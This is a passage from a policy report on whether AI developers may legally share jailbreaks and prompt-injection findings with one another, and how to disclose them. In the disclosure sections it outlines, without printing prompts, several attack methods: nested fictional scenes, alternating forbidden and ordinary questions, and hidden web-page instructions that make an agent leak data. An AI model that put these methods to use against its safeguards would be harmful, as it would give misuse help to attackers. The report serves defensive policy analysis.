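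Even if case C qualifies, it may run into the limits of the antitrust exemption. Developers may tell each other how an operation works and which internet addresses it uses. But a shared list of accounts resembles a customer list, and an agreement to refuse those customers could be seen as a boycott. It is safer for each developer to receive the technical evidence and decide independently whether to ban anyone.

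Sharing can be legal even without the exemption. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said in 2014 that properly designed exchanges of technical information about cyber threats were unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. A developer could argue the same about a jailbreak, since the prompts that defeat a competitor's filter reveal little about the competitor's prices. But the 2014 statement described how the two agencies intended to enforce the law, so it does not stop a private company from suing.

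The definition of a defensive measure also limits what developers can do about people copying their models. A developer might give suspicious accounts subtly wrong answers to ruin any model trained on those answers. If this substantially harmed someone else's system, the Act would not protect the technique or the sharing of it.

### When the evidence is a user's conversation

An internet address reveals little about a person by itself, but a conversation with a chatbot may mention the user's illness, employer and family troubles, along with details about people who have never used the product. The conversation is also the best evidence a developer has in case B. Engineers at another company would like to see all of it, because some jailbreaks work only after several harmless-looking messages.

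Under the 2015 Act, the developer must check for and remove information that it knows is personal and not directly related to the threat, either by hand or with software. Suppose a user writes that she is a nurse at a named clinic and needs to know a lethal dose to protect a patient. If the story is part of the jailbreak, another developer needs to know that the user posed as a health worker, but not the clinic's name or the patient's age and diagnosis. The developer sharing the prompt could replace these with invented details and test whether it still works.

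Removing personal details is hard even for ordinary cyber reports. Biometric Update quotes a review by the law firm Cadwalader that called this one of the most challenging duties for companies using CISA's automated sharing system. Free text makes it harder, because a person can be recognisable without being named. If someone mentions in a message that they are the only vet on a small island, they can be identified even after software has deleted every name and telephone number.

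Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026) reports that recent reviews by inspectors general had not found anyone sharing personal information in breach of the Act. But the automated system mostly carries technical indicators supplied by government agencies, so the reviews are reassuring about network data but provide little evidence of how well developers would remove personal information from thousands of conversations.

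The three cases call for different deletions. In case A, the conversation belongs to the victim, and the developer can usually leave out the mailbox's contents and report only that the agent sent invoice details to a certain address. In case C, names and payment details may be what links the accounts. If so, they are directly related to the activity, and the developer can keep them, provided that the activity counts as a threat.

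If case B falls outside the Act, removing the personal details does not bring the report under the Act's protection. The Act allows companies to share qualifying information despite other laws, so a developer whose report does not qualify still has to comply with those laws. One is the Stored Communications Act of 1986, which restricts when certain communication and data storage services may disclose their customers' messages. Whether a chatbot is such a service is debatable. If it is, the developer could still disclose a conversation with the user's consent, to protect its own rights or property, or to the authorities in an emergency that threatens someone's life. The emergency exception would cover alerting the police to a planned poisoning, but not sending the conversation to a competitor.

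Companies usually get users' consent through their terms of service. After the 2015 Act first lapsed, lawyers writing for Mondaq advised companies to review terms and contracts that mention collecting and sharing cyber security information. An AI developer could add a sentence saying that it may share users' jailbreak attempts with other developers. This would strengthen its legal position, although few users read such terms, and the people users write about have not agreed to them.

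For users in the European Union, the developer must also comply with the General Data Protection Regulation, which the American Act cannot override. Under the regulation's preamble, an organisation can have a legitimate interest in processing personal data to keep networks and information secure. The preamble describes that security in terms of availability, authenticity, integrity and confidentiality, so case B faces much the same difficulty in Europe. A developer could argue that preventing a biological attack is itself a legitimate interest, but it would have to weigh that interest against the user's privacy and send only the necessary data.

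The simplest way to reduce all these risks is to share less of the conversation. A developer can write a new prompt that uses the same method, check that it works, and send it with a description of the technique, so that no user's words leave the company. The recipient loses some detail, such as how many attempts the attacker made and what failed first, but it can still test its own model.

### What companies say in meetings

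People also share threat intelligence by talking. An engineer who is unsure whether a pattern is an attack may want to ask colleagues at other companies before writing anything down. The 2015 Act protects indicators and defensive measures in any form, but a frank discussion of why a safeguard failed could easily include information that is neither.

For almost two decades, companies and agencies held many such discussions through the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council (CIPAC). The Department of Homeland Security exempted the council from the federal law that normally makes advisory committees meet in public and publish their records, so a power company, for example, could describe a weakness to officials and competitors in private. The department ended CIPAC in March 2025, and the council's successor is called ANCHOR-CI.

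An AI developer invited to a meeting of this kind would need to know what legal protection it would have there. An exemption from open-meeting rules keeps outsiders away, but it does not prevent a user from suing if somebody reads their conversation aloud, or settle whether competitors may discuss which customers to ban. In case B, where the 2015 Act may not apply, the lack of protection could lead a cautious lawyer to tell the engineer not to attend.

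Gold Eagle, the new clearinghouse for software flaws, raises similar questions. *AI Driven Vulnerability Sharing* advises companies considering joining such schemes to ask how organisers will handle liability and confidentiality. A flaw in a software library is very likely to count as a security vulnerability under the Act, so companies in Gold Eagle are in a better legal position than a developer sharing a jailbreak.

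Companies can use contracts to get some of the protection that the law doesn't provide. The Frontier Model Forum's agreement, for example, limits what members may do with each other's jailbreaks. But a contract binds only the companies that sign it, so it cannot take away a user's right to sue or an antitrust agency's power to investigate.

### Expert views on the Act and AI

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, examined AI in cyber attack and defence in *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026). It interviewed officials, academics and companies, and held a meeting of experts over several days. Multiple experts named insufficient data sharing and fragmented regulation as key challenges. GAO included better sharing of threat information among 16 policy options, but did not present them as recommendations.

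Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026) reports that a GAO study relays some experts' concern that uncertainty about liability is a key reason companies hesitate to share information about AI tools. It adds that the information-sharing law predates generative AI, which makes AI-specific threats difficult to report. The study lists long-term liability protection as one option.

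GAO's findings are evidence of what informed people worry about, but GAO did not count the reports that companies withheld. The findings are also about cyber security, so they do not show whether experts would want the same protection for a jailbreak that helps with a biological weapon.

The Congressional Research Service, which advises members of Congress, notes that the Act does not specifically address AI. It suggests that Congress could add new kinds of attack and defence to the definitions, or word them generally enough to cover later technology. General wording would stay current for longer, but a company's lawyer would probably find it easier to rely on a definition that named jailbreaks.

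Congress could also require some sharing, for instance by companies that collect a lot of threat information, such as cloud providers. The Congressional Research Service raises this possibility without endorsing it. It compares the 2015 Act, under which sharing is voluntary, with the 2022 incident reporting law, which requires companies to tell the government about attacks that have already happened. Information shared under the 2015 Act can flow in every direction and may prevent an attack.

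CISA and its parent department could reduce some of the uncertainty without waiting for Congress. CNAS notes that the department's guidance on the Act, updated in November 2025, does not mention AI. A few examples would help, such as a prompt injection that qualifies and a jailbreak that does not. Guidance would not bind a court, but a company that followed it could at least show that it acted in good faith.

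### Two lapses and another deadline

Congress originally gave the Act ten years. It has let the Act expire twice since then:

- **1 October to 12 November 2025:** The Act lapsed for six weeks during a government shutdown. Congress then extended it to 30 January 2026 without changing anything else, as Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) explained to clients.
- **31 January to 3 February 2026:** It lapsed for three days before Congress extended it to 30 September.

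In September, a stopgap funding bill moved the Act's expiry date to 11 December (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*). Information that companies shared while the Act was in force stays protected after it expires, but information shared during a lapse does not get that protection. A developer that finds a prompt injection during a lapse therefore has to choose between warning others quickly and waiting for Congress to renew the Act. One Senate bill would have protected companies retroactively for the 2025 gap.

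Most of Congress seems to favour a long renewal. The House Homeland Security Committee unanimously approved one in 2025, and Senator Gary Peters, a Democrat, has sponsored two bipartisan bills that would extend the Act for ten years. Rand Paul, the Republican who chairs the Senate committee responsible, has blocked a long extension because he wants to add a provision on free speech.

The House then added a renewal of the Act to its annual defence policy bill, which it passed on 22 July 2026. Section 1706 of the bill would extend the Act through 2035. According to MeriTalk, it would also add legal definitions of AI and critical infrastructure, update the government's procedures and guidance, and address the use of AI strictly for cybersecurity purposes. The government would have to maintain the ability to share threat information in real time and to offer technical help to organisations that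 use it.

These changes would help developers less than the phrase "AI definitions" suggests. A definition of AI would make it clear that Congress had systems like language models in mind, and updated guidance might answer some of the questions about case A. But nothing in MeriTalk's description would make a trained refusal a security control, or make a jailbreak for a biological weapon a cybersecurity threat under the Act. WilmerHale's *Critical National Security Law, CISA 2015, Set to Expire* (2025) took a similar view of the House committee's 2025 bill, calling its AI amendments relatively minor and saying the bill would leave the core of the Act largely unchanged. If Congress passes section 1706 and does nothing more, case B could remain doubtful until 2035.

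The defence bill was in trouble in early December. The Senate had failed to begin debate on its version in July, by a vote of 50 to 46, after Democrats objected to military action involving Iran and to the bill's cost. Jewish Insider's *So much to do, so little time* (2026) reported that negotiators were considering attaching the defence bill to the next stopgap funding bill, although some leading members of the committees that write funding bills opposed this. *Thune Kicks Off Process For Senate Vote On Megabill That Includes NDAA* (Richman, 2026) reported that John Thune, the Senate majority leader, took the first procedural step towards a combined package on 3 December. The text was not ready, so companies could not yet tell whether the Act would be extended for nine years, for a few months or not at all.

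A renewal of a few months seemed quite possible. The White House had suggested a stopgap that could run until 31 March, according to CBS News' *Congress returns with short timeline to avoid government shutdown*. Prospects for a longer renewal may improve in January, when Democrats take control of the Senate. Maggie Hassan, who co-sponsored one of the ten-year bills, is the incoming chair of Paul's committee, according to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing*.

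Supporters disagree about whether to update the Act now. A 2025 article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, argued for a simple renewal because Congress is slow and a debate over new definitions could make it miss the deadline. The CNAS article argues that another renewal without changes would waste an opportunity. Daniel later proposed a compromise, a medium-term extension of the existing text to give Congress time to write new definitions for AI. This seems sensible because hasty wording about jailbreaks could exclude attacks not yet invented, or protect far more sharing of private conversations than intended.

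### Has the uncertainty reduced sharing?

Industry groups have warned of serious damage if the Act expires. On 1 November 2026, 35 business associations told the leaders negotiating the defence bill that defenders' speed "depends on the legal certainty CISA 2015 provides". The associations have an interest in keeping the protections, which benefit the banks, airlines, hospitals, water utilities and other companies they represent. CNAS quotes a legislative staffer who thought that letting the Act expire might reduce the flow of threat information by 80 to 90 per cent.

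Daniel has seen much less disruption, telling Roll Call a year after the first lapse that he had not noticed "too much change" in sharing without a long-term extension. He runs a sharing organisation and wants the Act renewed, so he has no obvious reason to play down the problem.

The two accounts can be reconciled, because the staffer was predicting what would happen without the Act, while Daniel was describing a year in which it was mostly in force. Companies that already trust each other and have contracts in place may keep sharing through a short gap, especially if they expect Congress to restore the protections. A permanent expiry could reduce sharing much more. The six-week lapse in 2025 could have been used to measure the effect, but there seems to be no public count of reports before, during and after it, so the prediction of 80 to 90 per cent is only one person's guess.

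Daniel thought the legal uncertainty might have discouraged organisations from starting to share or from sharing more. Of his points, this one matters most for AI developers, because many of them are new to these exchanges. A bank with ten years of experience already has the software, contracts and legal advice it needs. A young AI company would have to pay for all of these to join a system whose legal basis might disappear within months and might not cover its jailbreaks anyway.

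He also blamed lower staffing and budgets for CISA issuing fewer alerts and for NIST's decision to add context to only some of the software flaws it catalogues. A renewal through 2035 would not fix either problem.

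## Could a warning help attackers more than defenders?

Even when the law lets a developer share a jailbreak, sharing it may be unwise, because the prompt that helps another developer reproduce an attack also helps a criminal carry it out. Software companies have faced this problem for decades. Their usual answer is coordinated disclosure, in which the person who finds a flaw tells the company responsible and delays publication to give it time to fix the flaw. This is harder with AI models, mainly because a complete fix may not exist.

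### How coordinated disclosure works for software

Whoever finds a software flaw first notifies the vendor privately and sets a deadline. The vendor writes a patch, and then the vendor or the finder publishes the details so that customers know why to install it and other programmers can avoid the same mistake. If the deadline passes without a patch, the finder may publish anyway, which gives slow vendors a reason to hurry.

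Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* shows how long these steps can take. The policy covers flaws that Anthropic finds in other people's software. Anthropic currently works to a 90-day deadline. For flaws it reports from 1 January 2027, it will aim to publish after 30 days for serious flaws and 45 days for others, or when a patch comes out, if that is sooner. It aims for seven days if attackers are already using the flaw. If a maintainer hasn't replied within 15 days, Anthropic plans to take the report to an outside coordinator. It also generally waits 30 days after a patch before publishing full technical details, to give users time to install it.

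### Finding someone to notify

Someone who discovers a jailbreak may have no way to report it to the developer. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors*, examined 264 companies and found that 36 per cent had no channel for reporting flaws. Only 18 per cent explicitly mentioned risks specific to AI.

The largest developers do somewhat better. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) identifies OpenAI and Anthropic as the only leading developers with concrete routes for reporting jailbreaks. Both pay for universal jailbreaks that get help with biological threats, up to $35,000 under Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) and up to $50,000 under a programme that OpenAI (2026) expanded in July. A separate programme at OpenAI (2026) covers prompt injection. Google's programme excludes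 jailbreaks and prompt injection, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*, although Google still encourages people to report them.

| Programme | What it accepts | Secrecy |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, biology | Universal jailbreaks, from accepted applicants | Non-disclosure agreement, which covers even jailbreaks that Anthropic has fixed |
| Anthropic, cyber attacks | Jailbreaks of its Fable 5 model, from anyone | No agreement; the researcher coordinates the date of publication with Anthropic |
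| OpenAI, biology | Universal jailbreaks, from accepted applicants | Non-disclosure agreement |
| OpenAI, safety | Prompt injection that works at least half the time, but not jailbreaks | Not stated in the announcement |
| Google, AI products | Neither jailbreaks nor prompt injection | Does not apply |

OpenAI's threshold for prompt injection would exclude the fictional record for case A earlier in this report, where a hidden instruction made an agent leak data in 6 of 20 attempts. Yet at that rate, an attacker who got 1,000 agents to read the page might succeed about 300 times. A threshold makes reports easier to check, but this one is high for an attack that criminals can repeat with little effort.

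A researcher without a place in one of these programmes may have to rely on a general email address. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed xAI about a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the model had given clear instructions for building a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* also provides an email address for jailbreaks, but it does not cover adversarial testing of models. A researcher therefore can't be sure that Anthropic's promise not to sue people who report flaws in good faith applies to jailbreaks.

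Google justifies the exclusion by saying that fixing such problems takes long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave disagree, because some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks using a few examples. Gleave runs FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests models for developers, so he has a professional interest in better channels, but the gaps in the companies' policies are easy to confirm.

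When a jailbreak works on several companies' models, Anthropic's general policy encourages researchers to report it to each company separately. Under its biology programme, however, researchers need permission to disclose a jailbreak to anyone else, and it is unclear whether they may warn OpenAI about one that also works on ChatGPT.

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposed addressing these problems with standard forms for reporting AI flaws, broad disclosure programmes with legal protection for researchers, and a shared system for sending reports to everyone affected. In July 2026, researchers from several American universities released FLARE-AI, a free tool that provides part of such a system by sending reports to the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon. Developers can still ignore the reports they receive.

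### A deadline for seven developers

The Carnegie Mellon centre had already tried coordinated disclosure for jailbreaks. CERT Coordination Center's *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025) describes two methods that worked on many companies' models with almost identical prompts. In one, the user asked the model to imagine a fictional scene and then a second scene inside it. In the other, the user asked the model how it should not answer a request, then alternated between forbidden and ordinary questions.

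The centre notified Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Mistral and OpenAI on 6 March 2025, Meta on 18 March and X on 8 April. It published its note on 25 April, so most of the companies had 50 days' notice and X had 17. The note, which CISA sponsored, explains both methods in a few sentences but leaves out the prompts.

Customers could not tell from the note which models still had the weakness. Only one company, DeepSeek, provided a statement for the record. It called the finding a traditional jailbreak rather than a flaw in the system's architecture, and promised to keep improving its protections. The centre lists the status of the other six as "unknown", though it also reports that various vendors changed their services.

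Software scoring systems do not suit jailbreaks well either. Zero Day Initiative's *(0Day) OpenAI ChatGPT Improper Input Validation Model Policy Bypass Vulnerability* (December 2023) rated a trick that made ChatGPT violate OpenAI's policy by describing people or things in a picture 6.5 out of 10. It classed the trick as a serious loss of confidentiality, with no effect on integrity or availability. That may be reasonable for a picture of a private person, but these categories fit case B as badly here as they do in CISA's playbook.

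### What counts as a fix?

Anthropic's experience with Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 shows how much can go wrong after a flaw is reported privately but before it is fixed. Fable 5 came out on 9 June as the general-release version of Anthropic's powerful Mythos model, with extra safeguards against use in cyber attacks. Two days later, Amazon called administration officials about a report in which its researchers had got past those safeguards, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). On 12 June, the government banned foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and its less restricted version, Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

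The government's letter gave no details of its concern, and officials had provided only verbal evidence of the jailbreak, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, published that day. A developer can't fix much with only a spoken summary of the problem. Anthropic did obtain a report that it believed was the basis for the order, and it later reviewed the evidence with the government and Amazon.

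Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company trained a new classifier, which blocked the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time, and that the models returned on 1 July. The classifier also blocked more harmless requests during ordinary programming. Anthropic argued that the jailbreak had never been very dangerous, because less capable models, including its own Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same software flaws. The company had an obvious interest in saying so, and Axios' sources described the exposed capabilities as a threat to national security. The two sides had no agreed scale for deciding how urgent the report was.

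Even a good classifier may miss a reworded attack, so deploying one does not mark a clear point at which a system becomes safe, as a software patch can. Anthropic suspects that no developer can currently make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks. Consistent with this, UK AISI bypassed the safeguards of every system it tested, according to UKTN's *AI safeguards ‘improving’ but still ‘vulnerable’, report finds* (2025). A rule that allowed publication only after a complete fix could therefore keep a jailbreak secret forever.

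### Models that developers cannot patch

The developer of an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, can release a safer version but cannot change the copies that people already have. Giving the developer 90 days to prepare does not make those copies safer. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on vulnerability disclosure, points out that the problem extends to versions that other people have retrained, which nobody controls.

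Publishing a jailbreak for an open-weight model may still add less danger than it seems. A skilled attacker with the weights can train the model to stop refusing and doesn't need a clever prompt, so the prompt mainly helps people without that skill. It becomes more dangerous if it also works on a more capable closed model. CAISI estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model released in April 2026, was about eight months behind the best closed models at cyber attacks. If a jailbreak for a model like this also works on those closed models, it makes sense to warn their developers privately before anyone publishes the method.

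For case A, open weights strengthen the argument for a public alert. Thousands of organisations may run agents on downloaded copies, and the developer has no list of them. They can still protect themselves by limiting where their agents send data, but a private warning to the developer would never reach them.

### A worked example

Suppose a developer is outside the trusted group that receives private warnings. Attackers are already using a jailbreak against its model, and the developer can stop them once it learns of the method. Let *m* be the amount of misuse per week, *t* the number of weeks until the developer fixes the flaw, and *k* the factor by which publication increases misuse.

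If the warning stays private, the total misuse before the fix is *m* × *t*(private). If an agency publishes an alert, it is *k* × *m* × *t*(public). The public alert is better for this developer when

*k* × *t*(public) < *t*(private).

Suppose the private warning spreads so slowly that the developer takes 12 weeks to fix the flaw, while a public alert would lead to a fix in 3. Keeping the warning private results in 12*m* of harm. If publication makes misuse five times as common, the alert results in 5 × 3 × *m* = 15*m*, so secrecy is better. If misuse triples, the alert results in 9*m*, so publication is better. The harm is equal when publication makes misuse four times as common (*k* = 4).

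Someone could also tell the developer directly. If the developer needed the same three weeks, the harm would be 3*m*, far less than under either policy. In this example, adding one company to the private list does more good than publishing.

The calculation leaves out a great deal. The alert also reaches people who attack other developers' models, some of which may not be fixed yet. The fix may be incomplete, and a hastily written filter may block many innocent users. Misuse also varies in seriousness, and one successful request about a pathogen could matter more than a thousand about shoplifting. Copies of an open-weight model may have no fix under either policy, in which case publication adds (*k* − 1) × *m* of misuse every week.

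The formula fails if nobody is using the jailbreak yet. Both totals are then zero because *m* is zero, even though publication could lead attackers to start using the jailbreak. Before publishing, a developer should therefore search its logs for signs that attackers already know the method. If it finds none, the case for keeping the prompt private is much stronger.

### What happened after software disclosures

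Nobody seems to have published a reliable estimate of *k* for jailbreaks, but researchers have measured something similar for software. *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* compares flaws disclosed to everyone with flaws disclosed in a more limited way. Full disclosure made attacks spread faster and reach more of their potential targets. It also raised the risk of a first attack on any given day.

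However, the total volume of attacks did not change, according to a summary of the study from Temple University. Attackers began earlier and were more active, but each flaw was useful to them for less time. In the example's terms, a higher *k* and a shorter *t* roughly cancelled out. More systems came under attack, though, so the harm could still have been greater.

Publication probably shortens an attack's useful life only when the flaw can be repaired. Publishing a jailbreak that no developer can fix might bring the early burst of attacks without ending them sooner. If a developer can block the jailbreak, the result could be better than for software, because a change to a hosted model protects all its users at once.

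Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006) found in *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure* that patched flaws attracted more attacks, on average, than secret flaws or flaws published without a patch. One likely reason is that attackers can study a patch to find the flaw it fixed, then look for users who have not installed it. This matters less for a hosted model, though attackers can still prompt it to learn what a new filter blocks.

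### The case for openness

Keeping an attack method secret protects defenders only if attackers don't already know it, and they often do. *Most of 2023's Top Exploited Vulnerabilities Were Zero-Days* (Schneier on Security, 2024) reports that Five Eyes agencies found attackers first used most of 2023's most commonly exploited software flaws before the vendors had disclosed them. According to Mandiant figures reproduced by the security company ProjectDiscovery, the average time from disclosure to the first known attack fell from 63 days in 2018–2019 to 5 days in 2023, and since 2024 the first known attack has, on average, come before disclosure.

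These figures describe only flaws that attackers eventually used, so they don't show that attackers know about a typical flaw in advance. The agencies also found that attackers have the most success with a flaw in the two years after its disclosure. There is some direct evidence that keeping jailbreaks secret achieves little. One of the two people who wrote *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken* took part in research that combined simple, public techniques and found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models. Hiding one such combination would not delay a determined attacker for long.

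Outside researchers also find problems that developers miss. Before Fable 5's release, Anthropic, the US government, UK AISI and private testers spent thousands of hours trying to defeat its safeguards, yet Amazon's researchers still found a new bypass within days. Outsiders can also check repairs, but this is difficult if a confidentiality agreement covers jailbreaks that the company considers fixed. The person best placed to notice that a reworded jailbreak still works may be barred from telling anyone except the company.

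Requiring confidentiality can lead to uncontrolled publication, because some researchers refuse to sign the agreements and post their jailbreaks on X, where attackers and developers see them at the same time. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and UK AISI have welcomed the bounty programmes as a way to encourage responsible disclosure. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats* reports that both bodies also warned of the work involved in sorting submissions, and left open how public the programmes should be.

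### Between silence and full publication

In a staged release, defenders receive the details at different times. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that an independent clearinghouse notify all affected developers and the relevant government bodies at once, under an embargo that allows reasonable time for repairs. After the embargo, the finder could publish and receive credit. The clearinghouse would also publish how often developers receive jailbreak reports and how long they take to fix the problems, so outsiders could see whether developers were making repairs while the details were secret.

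Much depends on who is in the first stage. If the invented developer is outside a trusted group that takes three weeks to make its own repairs before an agency issues the alert, it suffers three weeks of ordinary misuse and then three weeks at the higher rate. If publication triples misuse, the total is 3*m* + 9*m* = 12*m*, no better than slow private sharing. The group is safer, but the outside developer would have done better with an immediate alert.

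Waiting can also reduce the danger because other tools may gain the same abilities in the meantime. Anthropic's draft scale for rating cyber jailbreaks measures how much a jailbreak gives attackers beyond what existing tools offer. Its example is Log4Shell, a serious software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find Log4Shell before then could have been severe, but the same jailbreak would rate zero now that every scanner detects the flaw. Publishing a jailbreak, however, can make it more severe, because the scale also scores how easily attackers can obtain the technique. A public technique gets the highest score, while one that a trusted reporter keeps confidential gets zero.

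Another compromise is to describe the technique without the prompt, as the Carnegie Mellon centre did. This stops people who would only have copied and pasted the prompt, but someone who understands language models could probably write a working version from the centre's few sentences. For the most dangerous subjects, even a short description may give away too much. Barton-Cooper and Gleave would keep full prompts and harmful answers confidential but let researchers describe their work in general terms after a fix or a set period.

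Instead of examples, developers can share a test, or a classifier like the one Anthropic built to detect nuclear misuse. But if a classifier leaked, attackers could try thousands of prompts against it on their own computers until one got through. A test is safer if a trusted organisation such as CAISI runs it. The developer would give CAISI access to its model and learn how many attacks succeeded, while CAISI would keep the prompts private. To fix any problem the test found, the developer would still need at least some examples.

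Small groups that use restrictive TLP markings can share full details, which makes repairs quicker. This approach suits a jailbreak for biological weapons, where a single leak could be disastrous, much better than it suits case A, where the likely victims would be outside the group. Each new member makes a leak a little more likely, but leaving a developer out means people can be harmed while its model remains vulnerable.

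## Who decides what counts as a threat, and who is warned?

Someone has to decide which attacks an exchange covers and which developers it warns. For language models, deciding which attacks to cover can become political. A warning about "manipulation" might mean that an attacker has hidden instructions in a web page, or only that a model is expressing opinions officials dislike. American politicians have argued for years about a similar problem at CISA, and their dispute is delaying a long-term renewal of the 2015 Act.

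### CISA and election posts

In 2018, the Department of Homeland Security set up a task force on foreign influence, which soon became part of CISA. During the 2020 election, under the first Trump administration, state and local officials told CISA about social media posts they considered false, and CISA forwarded these to the platforms, a practice known as "switchboarding". *The Mechanics of Government Censorship*, a Senate Commerce Committee report produced under Republican senator Ted Cruz, reproduces one exchange. A Maryland election official sent CISA a few tweets about mail-in ballots, and CISA passed them to Twitter, which later confirmed that it had acted on them under its own policies.

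Brian Scully, who ran this work, testified that the platforms made the decisions. Meta told the committee the same about Facebook and Instagram. But Scully accepted that the platforms would not have moderated the posts if nobody had pointed them out, and that CISA did not check whether the posts came from abroad. In January 2021, CISA broadened the team's remit to cover misinformation, disinformation and "malinformation", which means true information used out of context to mislead. A cyber security agency probably could not identify malinformation without judging political arguments.

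The committee's account is partisan. ABC News' *The Supreme Court rules for Biden administration in a social media dispute* quotes Jen Easterly, CISA's director under President Biden, as saying the agency "does not and has never censored speech". CyberScoop's *OIG audit calls for more clarity from CISA, DHS on disinformation mission* reports that CISA did not use switchboarding in 2022 and stopped working with platforms on disinformation after that year's election. When it resumed contact in 2024, it no longer tried to influence moderation.

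The committee also objects to the Biden administration's definition of AI red-teaming. The term traditionally meant attacking a system to find security flaws, but the administration's definition included looking for "harmful or discriminatory outputs". The committee sees this as the beginning of a censorship system for AI and wants Congress to restrict CAISI before considering new AI regulation. This argument is mostly a prediction about what officials would have done next, so it is weaker than the evidence about social media. Still, the definition would let a tester report a biased answer in the same way as a stolen password.

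### What the courts have decided

Under the First Amendment, officials may criticise speech and try to persuade a company to stop carrying it, but they may not threaten the company. The Supreme Court developed this rule in *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963). A Rhode Island commission had sent distributors lists of books it considered unsuitable for minors, told them the police had the lists too, and reminded them that it could recommend prosecutions. The Congressional Research Service's *Government Coercion of Private Speech* (2024) explains that the Court treated this as informal censorship but still allowed genuine consultation between officials and companies about how to obey the law.

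In *NRA v. Vullo*, decided in May 2024, the Court applied the rule to Maria Vullo, who regulated insurers in New York. After a school shooting in Florida, she urged insurers and banks to reconsider their ties with the National Rifle Association (NRA). The NRA alleged that she also offered to overlook one insurer's unrelated violations if it stopped insuring gun groups. The justices unanimously held that this would violate the First Amendment if true. Howe reports in *Supreme Court rules for NRA in First Amendment dispute* that Vullo's lawyer denied she had threatened anyone. The Court had not yet tested the allegations.

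Judges in such cases often consider the official's tone, her power over the company, whether the company felt threatened, and whether she mentioned any consequences. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Court put particular weight on Vullo's direct power over the insurers.

*Murthy v. Missouri*, decided the following month, was about social media and involved CISA directly. Missouri, Louisiana and several users claimed that federal officials had pressured platforms into removing posts. The Court dismissed the case six to three because the plaintiffs lacked standing, the legal right to sue. They had not shown that the officials were likely to harm them in future. Howe writes in *Justices side with Biden over government’s influence on social media content moderation* that Justice Barrett pointed out that platforms had moderated similar posts before the officials got involved.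 The three dissenting justices thought the White House had coerced Facebook.

The Court therefore never decided whether switchboarding was legal. The appeals court had changed its position on CISA within weeks, without explanation, according to Techdirt's *Supreme Court Sees Through The Nonsense, Rejects Lower Courts’ Rulings*.

The Trump administration settled *Missouri v. Biden* in March 2026 by agreeing to a court order. Under the order, CISA and two health bodies may not threaten social media companies with punishment to make them suppress protected speech, or "unilaterally direct or veto" their moderation decisions, as quoted in the Louisiana Attorney General's *Victory for free speech in Louisiana!*. All three may still give companies information that the companies are "free to use as they wish", according to the Free Speech Center at MTSU's *Missouri v. Biden, Consent Decree (2026)*.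 An ordinary technical warning would fit that description.

The order covers only Facebook, Instagram, X, LinkedIn and YouTube. It gives no direct protection to a chatbot's developer and does not bind CAISI or the NSA, although the First Amendment applies to both. The Free Speech Center at MTSU calls the order permanent, but The Daily Record's *US settles social media censorship case, bars agencies from threatening penalties* (2026) reports it lasts ten years.

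### When would a warning become pressure?

Suppose chatbots have started recommending one candidate in an election, and an agency contacts a developer about it. The agency could send any of these messages.

| Message | Risk to free speech |
|---|---|
| "These 40 web pages contain hidden instructions that your model obeys." | Low: the developer can block the method whichever candidate it helps |
| "A foreign government secretly runs these 40 sites." | Moderate: the fact is useful, but the sites may contain ordinary opinions |
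| "Your model is too favourable to this candidate." | High: the complaint is about the answer, and there may be no attack |
| "Your model is too favourable to this candidate, and we are reviewing your contract." | Very high: it looks like a threat |

An agency could test a draft by imagining that the hidden text supported the other candidate. If the agency would still send the warning, it is probably about the attack. The second message is harder to judge, because the Supreme Court held in *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965) that Americans have a constitutional right to receive foreign propaganda. A developer might reasonably want to know who runs the sites, but it should be free to do nothing about them.

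The sender matters as much as the wording. AI developers can ignore CISA's emails fairly safely because it cannot order them to do anything. They would find it harder to ignore the White House task force, whose leaders include the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission. A July 2025 executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, directs agencies to buy only language models that meet a standard of "ideological neutrality". A government can generally choose what it buys, but a developer that hopes to sell to it may treat a polite remark about bias as an instruction.

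Courts have not settled whether a model's answers are protected speech or, if they are, whose speech they are. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal judge declined at an early stage of the case to treat a chatbot's output as speech. Users would also struggle to sue the government after *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024). Someone whose post is removed knows it happened, but a chatbot's user cannot tell that an answer would have been different without an email from the government. The developer would know, but might not want to sue the government if it is also a customer.

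### Senator Paul's provision

Rand Paul, who has blocked a long renewal of the 2015 Act, told Roll Call that he wants a speech provision that would make it illegal to send the FBI to Twitter or Facebook to threaten them. In September 2025, he drafted a two-year renewal with new restrictions on CISA's speech-related activities. Friedman (2025), in *Sen. Paul floats draft bill to reauthorize CISA 2015*, reports that the draft would also have removed the exemption from public-records law for information companies share under the Act.

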